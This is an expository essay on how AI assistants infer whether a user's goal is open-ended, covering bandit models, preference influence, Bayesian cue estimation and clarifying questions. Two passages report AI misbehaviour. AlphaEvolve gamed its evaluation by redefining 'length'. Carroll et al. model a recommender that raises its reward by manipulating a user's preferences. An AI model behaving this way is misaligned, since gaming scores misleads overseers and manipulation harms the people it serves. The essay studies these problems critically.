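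In another version, the assistant moves first in each round and either picks an option itself or lets the human pick. It learns about the human's preferences only when it lets the human pick. The trained assistant first picked options evenly, so that the human could learn what each was worth. Then it let the human choose and watched. For the remaining rounds, it picked the option it had inferred to be best.

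An assistant trained for a user who already knew the rewards skipped the exploring stage. Dana and Luis differ in the same way. Dana already knows what she wants, so showing her a range of tones delays her draft without teaching her anything she needs. Luis is still finding out, and the assistant can learn more from his later choices once he has seen the range.

When the assistant treated a learner as someone who already knew the rewards, regret was higher than with no assistance for four of the five learning strategies. An assistant trained for the wrong learning strategy could also do harm. One simulated user, who was greedy but picked at random 10% of the time, gained 2.13 in total reward from an assistant trained for that strategy but lost 2.18 with one trained for Thompson sampling, a strategy that chooses each option in proportion to the probability that it is best.

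The assistant trained for the mostly greedy user helped a wider range of learners, improving the results of all four that had room to improve. All of these users were programs, though, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which strategies real people follow. The model also assumes that an option is worth the same whatever came before it, but a third restrained opening may bore Luis.

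### What choices reveal as the user learns

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) later studied an observer who sees a learner's choices but not the rewards, and who cannot intervene. They found that exploration helps the observer. Someone who always picks the best option shows which one it is, but not how much better it is than the rest. While the person is still comparing options, the pattern of their choices reveals more about the differences. They prove a trade-off in which the less a person explores, the less accurately the observer can estimate the rewards.

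An observer may also want to know what the learner currently believes, whether or not it is true. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, recover these beliefs from the probability that a learner picks each option. This works only while the learner is still exploring. Once the learner picks one option nearly every time, many different beliefs would produce the same behaviour, and small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the estimated beliefs. The method also needs a good estimate of those probabilities, which four or five messages from Luis would not provide.

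Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* how much an assistant loses by not seeing the rewards. In their model, a system recommends one option at a time and sees only whether the user accepts it. The user rejects an option only when another is clearly better in their experience so far. An acceptance may therefore mean that the user likes the option or just that they don't know yet, so rejections are more informative. The system has to let the user gain experience before it can safely rule out options the user rejects.

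To find the best option with error probability δ, a system that can't see the rewards must make a number of recommendations that grows in proportion to 1/δ. If it could see them, the number would grow only with log(1/δ). Cutting the error probability from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many recommendations, rather than the roughly twice as many it would take if the system saw the rewards.

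These results are consistent if the assistant separates what Luis believes now from what he would prefer after more experience. His early choices are good evidence of his current beliefs, which may be wrong, but his later rejections are better evidence of what to leave out of the essay.

### Preferences that change between rounds

In the bandit, Luis's preferences stay the same, and he learns about them. In the games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the preference can change every round, but the human always knows it. Their assistant also sees the reward after each round, while Chan's assistant never sees it.

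Regret here is how far the pair falls short of the 63% share that the algorithms guarantee in the long run. Total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average gap per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The method pairs a human who rarely changes policy with an assistant that adapts quickly when the human does.

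The rate improves to √T if the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code in which a sequence of human actions specifies a new policy for the assistant. Halving the gap then takes only four times as many rounds. In a conversation, a user can do much the same thing by saying something like "from now on, keep it under a page."

Both rates require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why with a game in which the assistant earns 1 for naming the human's current preference. There are three possible preferences, but the human has only two signals. In hindsight, the players could have been right at least two-thirds of the time by using a fixed pair of policies that ignored the rarest preference. But an opponent who sees the history can always choose a preference that the players will identify with probability at most one half. The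 players therefore fall short of the best fixed pair by at least 1/6 per round, however long they play.

Luis responds to what he reads, but he does not choose his preferences to defeat the assistant. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences might respond. To help him, an assistant has to assume something about how drafts change what he wants.

### Helping to form a goal or steering it

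An assistant that can predict how drafts will change what Luis wants can also use drafts to change what he wants. If its developer rewards it for satisfying him, the easiest way to get the reward may be to make him want an essay that is easy to write.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalise this concern with a model in which the reward parameter θ is part of the changing state, so an assistant's action can alter both the world and the way the person judges it. One of their examples is Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values being shown conspiracy material at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If the system maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them, it converts him, because the total is zero after two rounds and positive from the third on.

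Using only Bob's original judgement would prevent this, but if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would hold him to that belief even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants to become a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows only his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him in that life, unhappy.

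The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts.

| Judgement that counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Permits any influence that wins final approval |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve their judgement |
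| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The person's at this moment, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| One that the designer considers correct | The designer must choose it, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| All the judgements the person could come to hold, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

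Every rule either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The same mathematics can also describe both education and manipulation, so the model alone isn't enough to tell them apart. If Bob were learning to enjoy difficult music, for example, many people would approve of a system that got him through the unpleasant first round.

Chan's assistant also influences its user, but only by providing experience. The average rewards are fixed, so writing a restrained opening can show Luis that he likes restraint but cannot make him like it. At worst, the assistant can keep him from trying something better. The objection is much stronger if Luis has no leaning yet and constructs one from what he reads.

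Psychological evidence suggests that people do construct some of their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less. The effect is most common when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, as Luis's is. Even asking him to pick between two openings may therefore strengthen a preference he barely had.

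Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence is the main purpose of some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots. The last rule in the table, ParetoUD, is their attempt to allow it. The rule permits an influence only if every version of the person that could result would judge the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. For Bob, only inaction meets this condition.

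Kanwal and Tran reply that this is too much to ask, because any system people use regularly will shape what they want. They would let the assistant pursue the person's well-being within limits on how it changes the person. These limits cover how much conflict it creates between immediate wants and longer-term values, and how much the person would regret the whole course of events when looking back from the end. They also want to limit manipulation and keep the person's beliefs accurate.

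The test of regret has a weakness because it relies on the person's judgement after the assistant has influenced them. In Carroll's table, for example, Bob has no regrets once he has been converted. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the limits on manipulation and false belief. Kanwal and Tran offer it as a sketch, without a tested way of measuring regret, manipulation or false belief.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) instead considers why a preference changed, and distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A later choice that reflects careful thought deserves more weight than one made without considering all the information. An assistant would therefore treat Luis's "I read all four and the quiet one is true" differently from "fine, use that one". The distinction is useful, but an assistant cannot make it if it sees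 only which option the user chose.

### Mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve

A Google DeepMind study shows people revising what they ask for over months of real work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) observed 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a computer program to raise its score. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that calculates the score. A run can last days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

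The participants were faculty and senior researchers from universities in the United States and Europe. Each had a 45-minute introduction and then used the system for three months on problems they chose. Together they created more than 2,300 experiments. The study team interviewed them after three or four weeks, and also collected system logs and messages from a channel that the participants shared with the developers. Two researchers coded the interviews and messages independently, then compared their codes and settled the differences.

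Bäuerle and colleagues observed participants discovering and refining their goals by working with the system, which they call "intentmaking". Participants alternated between this and "sensemaking", or interpreting the results. Many began with a brief description and treated the system's first set-up as disposable. One deliberately planned little, expecting that correcting the system's first guess would take less effort. Participants typically ran short experiments, changed the set-up and started again before committing to a run of several days.

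Much of the revision concerned the score. One participant wanted to slice every edge in a geometric problem with as few hyperplanes (flat planes generalised to any number of dimensions) as possible. AlphaEvolve made little progress because the score did not show whether a failed attempt was close. The participant suggested partial credit, so that a score of 5.1 would mean a solution needed six hyperplanes but had nearly worked with five. They also warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the development team proposed a high penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through imperfect solutions while still favouring complete ones.

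Other participants added a second measure as a check, such as the best score among solutions that broke no rules. They also rewrote experiments after AlphaEvolve found a way to cheat. In one case, it raised its score by creating a new type of list and redefining "length", which the participant had not thought to forbid.

These revisions are only partly a case of people learning what they want. The participant with the hyperplanes had a clear completion condition from the start and was learning how to express it as a score that would guide the search. In *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, a commentary on the study, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen distinguishes between a person's broad ambition, the criteria that make it workable, and the form that the AI can optimise. Only the form changed in the hyperplane case. Luis lacks the criteria as well as the form. Bäuerle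 and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe participants experimenting on the mathematics and on AlphaEvolve at the same time.

The study had no comparison group, and its authors work for the company that built the system. Unlike most users, the participants had results that a computer could check, faced no strict limits on computing, and could ask the developers for help. The experiment records are good evidence that experts repeatedly revise their specifications, but the study did not test whether the interface led to better goals.

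It also did not measure steering, although the interface steered participants to some extent. The assistant that set up experiments had instructions describing which kinds of problem statement suited AlphaEvolve, and it guided participants towards them. For example, the developers had learned that AlphaEvolve packs spheres better when the user asks for a program that searches for an arrangement, rather than for the arrangement itself. Guidance like this changes the method but not the mathematical goal, so a participant would probably welcome it. The line between method and goal is harder to draw with Luis's essay, because an assistant that guides him towards the tones it writes best also helps decide what he will want to say.

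## Estimating the kind of goal from words and behaviour

An assistant can keep a running estimate of how likely it is that its user's goal is open-ended. It starts from a base rate, the share of users in that setting whose goals are open-ended. With every message, it raises or lowers the estimate based on what the user says and does, and between messages it allows for the chance that the goal has changed.

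The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 0.30 means odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Every cue has a likelihood ratio: how often users with an open-ended goal produce it, divided by how often users with a bounded goal do. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 favours an open-ended goal, and a ratio below 1 favours a bounded one.

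Suppose that 30% of users have open-ended goals, and a user's first message is "heat pumps". If a bare topic is three times as common from users with open-ended goals as from users with bounded ones, the probability that this user's goal is open-ended rises to 0.56. The user then asks how heat pumps compare with gas boilers and pellet stoves. If that request is twice as common from users with open-ended goals, the probability rises to 0.72. The third message is "I need a one-page table for my landlord by Friday." If a stated deadline and format are four times as common from users with bounded goals, the probability falls to 0.39. The 30% and all three ratios are invented.

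So far the calculation treats the goal as fixed, but someone who was browsing at the first message may know what they want by the third. If there is a chance s that the goal switches from one kind to the other between messages, the assistant adjusts its estimate p before reading the next one:

adjusted p = (1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p)

With a 10% chance of switching, 0.56 becomes 0.55 before the second message, and 0.71 becomes 0.67 before the third. The final estimate is 0.33.

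| User's message | Ratio | Estimate if the goal is fixed | Estimate with 10% switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Topic only | 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Request for comparisons | 2 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Deadline and format | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Switching matters more in long conversations. Suppose a user sends ten messages in a row, each with a ratio of 2. With a fixed goal, the estimate rises to 0.998, and a deadline and format then lower it only to 0.99. With 10% switching, the estimate can't exceed 0.90 just before a message arrives, so the same deadline and format lower it to 0.69 or less. An assistant needs this flexibility when Luis spends a morning reading openings and then decides he wants 800 words for his sister.

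Assuming that both kinds of goal are equally likely to switch also pulls the estimate towards 0.50 when there is no new evidence, whatever the base rate. People probably settle on a goal more often than they abandon one. If 14% of open-ended goals become bounded between messages and 6% of bounded goals become open-ended, the estimate drifts back to 0.30 instead, and the heat pump example ends at 0.27.

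### Base rates from studies of chatbot use

The large studies of chatbot use sort messages by other criteria, so a developer cannot look up the base rate of each kind of goal. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated tools to classify a sample of ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were "Asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "Doing" (requesting an output) and 11% were "Expressing" (everything else).

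Doing, like the output-seeking category in *The New Shape of Search*, probably includes both bounded and open-ended goals, since both Dana and Luis would fit it. Asking also includes both kinds, because a user can ask for the date speed skating entered the Olympics or for everything there is to know about Senegal. The classifier instructions in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses the same three categories, could wrongly suggest that Doing is bounded and the other two are open-ended, because their examples of Doing include making an email more formal and extracting names and dates into a data file.

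Most people in the Expressing category want something, even though the category seems to have no natural end. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One of the two researchers read 400 conversations in which Expressing was the most common label, and nearly all of them contained a request for information, advice or a task. One user, for example, listed symptoms and then asked a bounded question about what a newly prescribed medicine does. Because only one person read the conversations and nobody checked the coding, this is a description of the category rather than a measurement, but it is enough to show that Expressing is a poor stand-in for open-ended.

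*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem, even though it uses the word "open-endedness". The researchers trained classifiers on 3,077 hand-labelled queries and applied them to more than 1.8 million real ones. About 40% sought information, and about 60% of those, or roughly a quarter of all queries, were "analytical", meaning that the answer needs interpretation, comparison or judgement. This label describes the answer, but doesn't show whether the user could say when to stop. Someone who asks for the pros and cons of living in France may want five bullet points for a class, or may be wondering what to do with the next ten years.

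Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies conversations by what they produce. In the chat and Cowork versions of Claude, 93% of conversations produced an output, but the most common output was an explanation, which could serve an open-ended or a bounded goal. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that just over half of Claude.ai conversations were "augmentation", in which the user learns, iterates on a task or gets feedback. This sounds closer to exploration, although people also iterate towards a result they specified at the start. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) assigns a request for a detailed prompt for making cinematic portraits to "knowledge exploration" because the user wants guidance on a later task, even though the user could say exactly what would count as done.

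Goals are difficult to infer partly because researchers usually label messages without knowing what the person was trying to accomplish. In *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, Kilian and Elsweiler (2026) interviewed eight clerks at an airport information desk instead of relying on logs. Even a question beginning "Where is" was ambiguous, because some travellers wanted a location and others wanted directions.

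A developer could convert the published shares into a base rate by guessing what percentage of messages in each category are open-ended. Guesses of 40% for Asking, 15% for Doing and 50% for Expressing give a base rate of 0.31, close to the one in the heat pump example. Lower guesses of 20%, 5% and 30% give 0.15, and higher guesses of 60%, 30% and 80% give 0.50. If the goal is assumed to stay fixed, the same three messages about heat pumps would give final estimates of 0.21 and 0.60 from these two base rates. When there are only a few messages, the base rate can therefore determine which kind of goal looks more likely.

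The right figure also depends on the setting. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Doing is over twice as common in work use of ChatGPT as in other use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so its figures would be a bad starting point for a programming assistant. Individual users also change over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, typically 20 months apart, and found that the share of Expressing conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points.

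A better base rate would come from asking a sample of the assistant's own users, before work starts, whether they could say what would count as done. Their answers would directly measure whether their goals are open-ended or bounded, at least for users who know what they want well enough to answer.

### Six search tasks

Estimating likelihood ratios requires evidence about how people with each kind of goal behave, and the most detailed evidence comes from search. In *Is Exploratory Search Different?*, Athukorala, Głowacka and colleagues (2016) gave people tasks of known types and recorded their behaviour, which avoided having to guess each person's goal from a log.

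They defined an exploratory task as one with no single answer and no clear criterion for ending the search, which is close to having no completion condition. They also considered complexity, or how many paths the search might take. "Core" exploratory tasks were open-ended and complex, and core lookup tasks were precise and simple. Each category also had a borderline task that combined one exploratory feature with one lookup feature.

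| Task | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Core exploratory | Learn as much as possible about reinforcement learning |
| Planning | Core exploratory | Plan a talk on deep neural networks |
| Comparison | Borderline exploratory | Collect papers for an essay comparing supervised and unsupervised learning |
| Fact-finding | Core lookup | Find how the first paper on a method defined it |
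| Navigation | Core lookup | Find the paper that introduced a well-known model |
| Question answering | Borderline lookup | List three common sampling methods |

The participants were 32 computer science researchers and students who had taken a course in machine learning but did not work in it. Each did all six tasks in varying order, with up to 15 minutes per task. They used a search page modelled on Google Scholar that listed 40 results at a time, seven of them visible without scrolling. Athukorala and colleagues excluded two people who did badly on more than one task.

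The first query was longer in the core lookup tasks than in the core exploratory ones. People looking for a particular paper typed queries such as "what's the first article on latent Dirichlet allocation", while people learning about a subject typed its name. Participants also scrolled further in all three exploratory tasks than in the core lookup tasks, and took longer to finish. The difference in scrolling appeared only after the first click. Before that, people mostly looked at the top results whatever the task, and eye tracking showed no reliable difference in where they looked.

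Other measures distinguished only knowledge acquisition from lookup. Participants averaged 493 seconds on their first query in that task, compared with 116 in fact-finding, and clicked twice as many results. Planning and comparison did not differ reliably from lookup on either measure. A system that relied on clicks would therefore detect the open-ended goal of someone studying a new field but not of someone planning a talk.

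Athukorala and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the category, leaving out completion time because it isn't available until the task is over. The classifier was right about 85% of the time on the four core tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 60.3% when the borderline tasks were included.

If the classifier is equally accurate on both categories, these figures can be converted into likelihood ratios. At 85% accuracy, a verdict of "exploratory" has a ratio of 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, which would raise a base rate of 0.30 to 0.71. At 60.3%, the ratio is only about 1.5, which would raise the same base rate to 0.39. Real requests include many borderline cases, so the second figure is probably the safer one to use.

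Question answering was the main source of error. When Athukorala and colleagues relabelled it as exploratory, accuracy across all six tasks rose to 75.6%. Participants looking for three sampling methods often began by searching for the topic alone and kept searching after they had an answer, and 18 of them said they were checking it. One searched for "sampling methods", then two particular methods, then the first of those again, and finally "sampling".

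But that task is bounded, since three correct methods complete it. The new label makes people's behaviour easier to predict by dropping the distinction an assistant needs. Much of what the classifier detected was evidently unfamiliarity and checking, which can occur with either kind of goal. The comparison task had the opposite problem. Some participants studied each subject separately, while others typed "difference between supervised and unsupervised learning", as if looking up a fact.

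### Which signals carry over to chat

The experiment predates today's chat assistants, so its measurements do not apply to them directly. The right-hand column below is inferred from how chat works, not measured.

| Signal | In the search experiment | In chat |
|---|---|---|
| Length of first query | Longer for core lookup | Word count is unreliable, but the number of specific requirements may work |
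| Scroll depth | Greater for exploration, after the first click | Mostly lost, because there is no ranked list and the assistant determines how long the reply is |
| Completion time | Longer for exploration, but also for question answering | Known only at the end, and pauses may be time spent on something else |
| Clicks and reading time | Reliably higher only for knowledge acquisition | Available only if a reply includes links or files |
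| Gaze | No reliable difference | Rarely available, and no loss |

Query length is the signal whose meaning changes most between search and chat. People have little reason to explain themselves to a search engine, so extra words usually narrow the search. In chat, people add background. Luis could write 300 words about his bad year without giving a single requirement for the essay, while Dana can give all of hers in "500 words, plain tone, noon". An assistant should therefore consider what the words rule out rather than how many there are.

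The number of turns depends heavily on the product, which limits its use as a replacement for completion time. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. The median session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contained a single user message, although the requests were similar. An assistant that treated many turns as a sign of exploration would classify most of the chat users as exploring, but not most of the Claude Code users.

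Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users, who had signed up at least six months earlier, were more likely to iterate on their work and less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. A request for another version may therefore reflect the user's habits as much as the goal. The ratio for any such cue has to be estimated from similar users of the same product.

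Chat has an advantage over search because users can say outright that they are "just curious" or "only need the final number". Such a remark probably warrants a more extreme ratio than any amount of scrolling.

### Reasoning backwards from actions

If there are no records from similar users, a developer can calculate likelihood ratios from a model of how people pursue goals. Bayesian inverse planning does this by assuming that people choose actions that are reasonably efficient for what they want. For each possible goal, the system works out what an efficient person would do, then favours the goals under which the observed actions make most sense:

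P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(first action | goal) × P(second action | goal) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and each action's probability also depends on the situation at the time. A common rule for that probability is

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

where the cost is the effort needed to reach the goal if the person starts with that action. The number β sets how efficient the system expects people to be. At zero, they act at random and their actions reveal nothing, while at high values even a small detour counts heavily against a goal.

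Suppose a friend walks into the kitchen for either a snack or tea and opens the fridge. Someone who wants a snack needs two steps if they start with the fridge and four if they start with the kettle. Someone who wants tea needs four steps if they start with the fridge and three if they start with the kettle. With β at 1, a person who wants a snack opens the fridge first with probability 0.88, and a person who wants tea opens it first with probability 0.27. If the two goals were equally likely at the start, the probability of a snack after the fridge is opened is 0.77.

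To judge whether a goal is open-ended, an assistant could include goals of both kinds among its hypotheses and add up the probabilities of the open-ended ones. But an open-ended goal has no endpoint from which to measure a cost, so the developer would have to use expected reward instead, such as the value of each new result minus the effort of getting it.

The model also has to recognise actions that people take to learn. Luis's request for four contrasting openings makes sense if he is trying to find out what he likes, but it is a poor way to finish an essay, because he will discard at least three of them. A system that scored his actions only by their progress towards a finished text would rate him as inefficient.

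People can recognize this sort of purpose in others. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and Understanding Epistemic Actions*, filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to find out either how many objects it held or what shape they were. Other people who watched the videos could tell from the movements alone which of the two each volunteer was trying to learn, even when the contents were the same for both tasks.

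Both of those questions had a definite answer, so the observers were distinguishing between two bounded goals, not between exploring and finishing. The experiment still supports the idea that people act in recognisable ways when they are trying to learn something. In a conversation, the assistant would have to recognise this from the user's requests, such as a request for deliberately different versions or for an example the user has no plan to use.

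### Very large sets of goals

Inverse planning takes longer the more goals it has to consider, and nobody could list everything a person might want from an assistant. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people infer others' goals by thinking of a few likely ones and then checking them against what they have seen.

They tested this with a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters, with 145 to 807 candidates in each round. Their program suggests words by completing the letters already stacked, like autocomplete on a phone. It calculates how someone spelling each word would act, gives more weight to words that fit the observed moves, and drops most of those that fit badly. After each move, it suggests new words and repeats the process.

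The check matters because an obvious completion may not fit the person's actions. If the blocks read "ink" and there is a loose "p", the obvious word is "pink". But if the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes harder to finish. A program that only completes words would keep suggesting "pink", while one that also considers the person's plan would drop it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 100 people eight rounds each from a set of 16 and let them add and remove guesses along the way. They measured how far each program's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined method scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many words it tracked at a time. Checking every possible word scored 0.31, and completing words without checking scored 0.30 to 0.32. When the researchers compared two halves of the human group, the overlap was 0.44. The combined method's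 lead is modest, and the researchers tuned the program's settings to resemble people. But the version that best matched people tracked only two words at a time, which suggests that people need very few hypotheses to make reasonable guesses.

Considering only a few hypotheses also makes it easy to get stuck on a wrong one. In some rounds, the first moves suggested the wrong word, and people kept their early guesses even after the evidence had changed. The program made the same mistake when it kept only two words. A chat assistant that proposed goals this way could decide from "personal essay" that the user wants a finished draft, then interpret every later message to fit that guess. To avoid this, it should always keep at least one open-ended and one bounded hypothesis under consideration.

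As in Fu and colleagues' study of the robot arm, "open-ended" in the paper's title describes the list of possible goals, and each goal on it is bounded.

### Combining actions with instructions

People often say less than they mean because they expect their actions to make the rest clear. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that interprets a person's words and actions together. CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan for themselves and the system, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions a few of the plan's steps aloud. For each possible plan, it calculates how likely the person's actions are, uses a language model to estimate how likely their words are, and combines the two likelihoods.

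In one test, a person and a robot move around a maze to reach one of four coloured gems behind locked doors. The person walks partway and then says something like "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. The route shows which gem the person is heading for, and therefore which key they need. In another problem, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both.

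Across 30 such problems, CLIPS gave the correct gem an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 using the instruction alone and 0.31 using the actions alone, which is barely better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. The average for 100 human participants was 0.67. In a second set of problems, involving household chores, the averages were 0.63 for CLIPS, 0.37 for the instruction alone and 0.25 for the actions alone.

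The problems somewhat favoured CLIPS, because the researchers designed them around ambiguous instructions and the simulated person it helped followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The results are good evidence that words and actions can clarify each other, but weaker evidence of how often they would in ordinary use. As in the game with blocks, every goal had an endpoint.

For a chat assistant, the closest equivalent of the person's movements is what they do with a reply. Dana's "thanks, looks good" is much stronger evidence that she has what she wanted if she also copies the draft into the scholarship form. If Luis says the same thing but leaves the draft untouched and opens a blank page, he may still be looking.

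CLIPS also takes the assistant's own actions as given and infers the user's goal only from what the user says and does. If a robot that had stood still so far instead assumed that its own behaviour was part of the user's plan, it would infer that the user wants a gem that requires no help, and would keep standing still.

An assistant can make the same mistake in conversation. After offering four openings, it could see that the discussion is full of alternatives and conclude that the user is exploring, even though it introduced those alternatives itself. Dana would also have to say something about the four openings if the assistant offered them. It is more useful to ask how differently users with each kind of goal would respond to the offer.

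### When cues overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each cue adds its own information about the goal. In the heat pump example, someone who knows little about the subject may send a bare topic and then ask for comparisons, whatever kind of goal they have. If the second message were entirely predictable from the first, its ratio would be 1 instead of 2. The estimate would stay at 0.56, and the deadline and format would then lower it to 0.24 instead of 0.39.

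Splitting one cue into two can also cause double counting. In the example, "a one-page table by Friday" is a single cue with a ratio of 0.25. If an assistant counted the deadline and the format separately and gave each a ratio of 0.25, the final estimate would fall to 0.14, although the user had said nothing more. With enough overlapping cues, an assistant can become almost certain of either answer from very little evidence.

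In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, language and topic overlap as evidence, because people choose a language partly according to the subject. In India, 89% of Doing conversations were in English, compared with 69% of Expressing conversations, so a message in another language, taken alone, favours Expressing over Doing by a ratio of almost 3. Among conversations on the same topic, however, the typical gap between Expressing and the other categories across the four countries was only 0.8 percentage points. A classifier that had already taken the topic into account would therefore gain almost nothing from the language, and one that multiplied both ratios would count the topic twice.

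One remedy is to estimate each ratio only among users who have already produced the earlier cues. For the second message about heat pumps, the developer would take the people who began with a bare topic and measure how much more often those with open-ended goals then asked for comparisons. This needs far more data, because few users will share the same history after several messages. The developer could instead model the common cause of the cues, as CLIPS does by modelling the plan behind both the words and the actions. For a chat assistant, that cause might be how well the user knows the subject. A developer who can do neither could move the ratios closer to 1, so that each cue changes the estimate less.

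## Choosing whether to act, ask or show options

After estimating whether a goal is open-ended, the assistant can do the work straight away, ask a question first, or show the user several possibilities. The best choice depends on the estimate, how much each reply would help users with each type of goal, and how much of the user's time it would take.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it for a clarifying question as

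V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, and y is the outcome, meaning whatever the assistant finally produces. U(y) is the outcome's utility, a number for how much it is worth to this user. E means an average weighted by probability, and max_y means that the assistant picks the outcome with the highest average utility. The term before the minus sign is the expected utility of the best outcome the assistant could produce after hearing the answer, averaged over all the answers the user might give. The term after the minus sign is the expected utility of the best outcome it could produce now.

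Suppose Dana's assistant knows everything about her essay except the tone. It thinks she wants a plain tone with probability 0.7 and a formal one with probability 0.3. A draft in the right tone is worth 10 to her, and one in the wrong tone is worth 0. If the assistant does not ask, its best choice is a plain draft, with an expected worth of 7. If it asks, it gets the tone right every time, which raises the expected worth by 3 to 10. The formula leaves out the trouble of answering, so the assistant should ask only if Dana would rate that trouble at less than 3.

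Some gaps in a request matter much more than others. M R and colleagues imagine a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

If Luis would reply "I don't know" whatever tone he would eventually prefer, his answer gives the assistant no evidence. The best draft is the same before and after the question, so the two terms are equal and the question has no value, though it still takes up his time. In theory the value never falls below zero, because the assistant can ignore an uninformative answer. But Luis might say "funny, I suppose" just to give an answer, and an assistant that believed him could write a worse draft than if it hadn't asked.

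But he can react to a draft, and his reaction depends on what he likes. Suppose he would settle on one of five equally likely tones and would recognise it on sight. A single draft in one of those tones is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. Four openings in four different tones include the right one with probability 0.8, so they are worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The openings must differ in tone, since four in the same tone would still be worth about 2. The calculation also assumes that Luis already leans towards one of the tones, rather than forming a preference as he reads.

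### Horvitz's calendar assistant

Software designers were considering when a program should ask and when it should act long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out 12 principles for programs in which either the user or the software can take the next step. M R and colleagues draw on two in particular: considering uncertainty about the user's goals, and using dialogue to resolve the key uncertainties while taking into account the risk of bothering the user needlessly. Other principles concern choosing a good moment to interrupt, making the service easy to start and dismiss, and continuing to learn from the user.

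Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

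To choose, Horvitz assigned a utility to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. If p is the probability that the user has the goal G, then the expected utility of taking the action A is

p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)

where ¬G means that the user does not have the goal. Doing nothing and asking have formulas of the same form, and the program picks whichever option scores highest.

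For example, suppose that helping a user who wants help has a utility of 1, as does staying quiet when they don't want it. Either mistake has a utility of 0, and asking has a utility of 0.8 in both cases. If the user wants help with probability p, the expected utility is p for acting, 1 − p for staying quiet, and 0.8 for asking. The program should stay quiet when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8.

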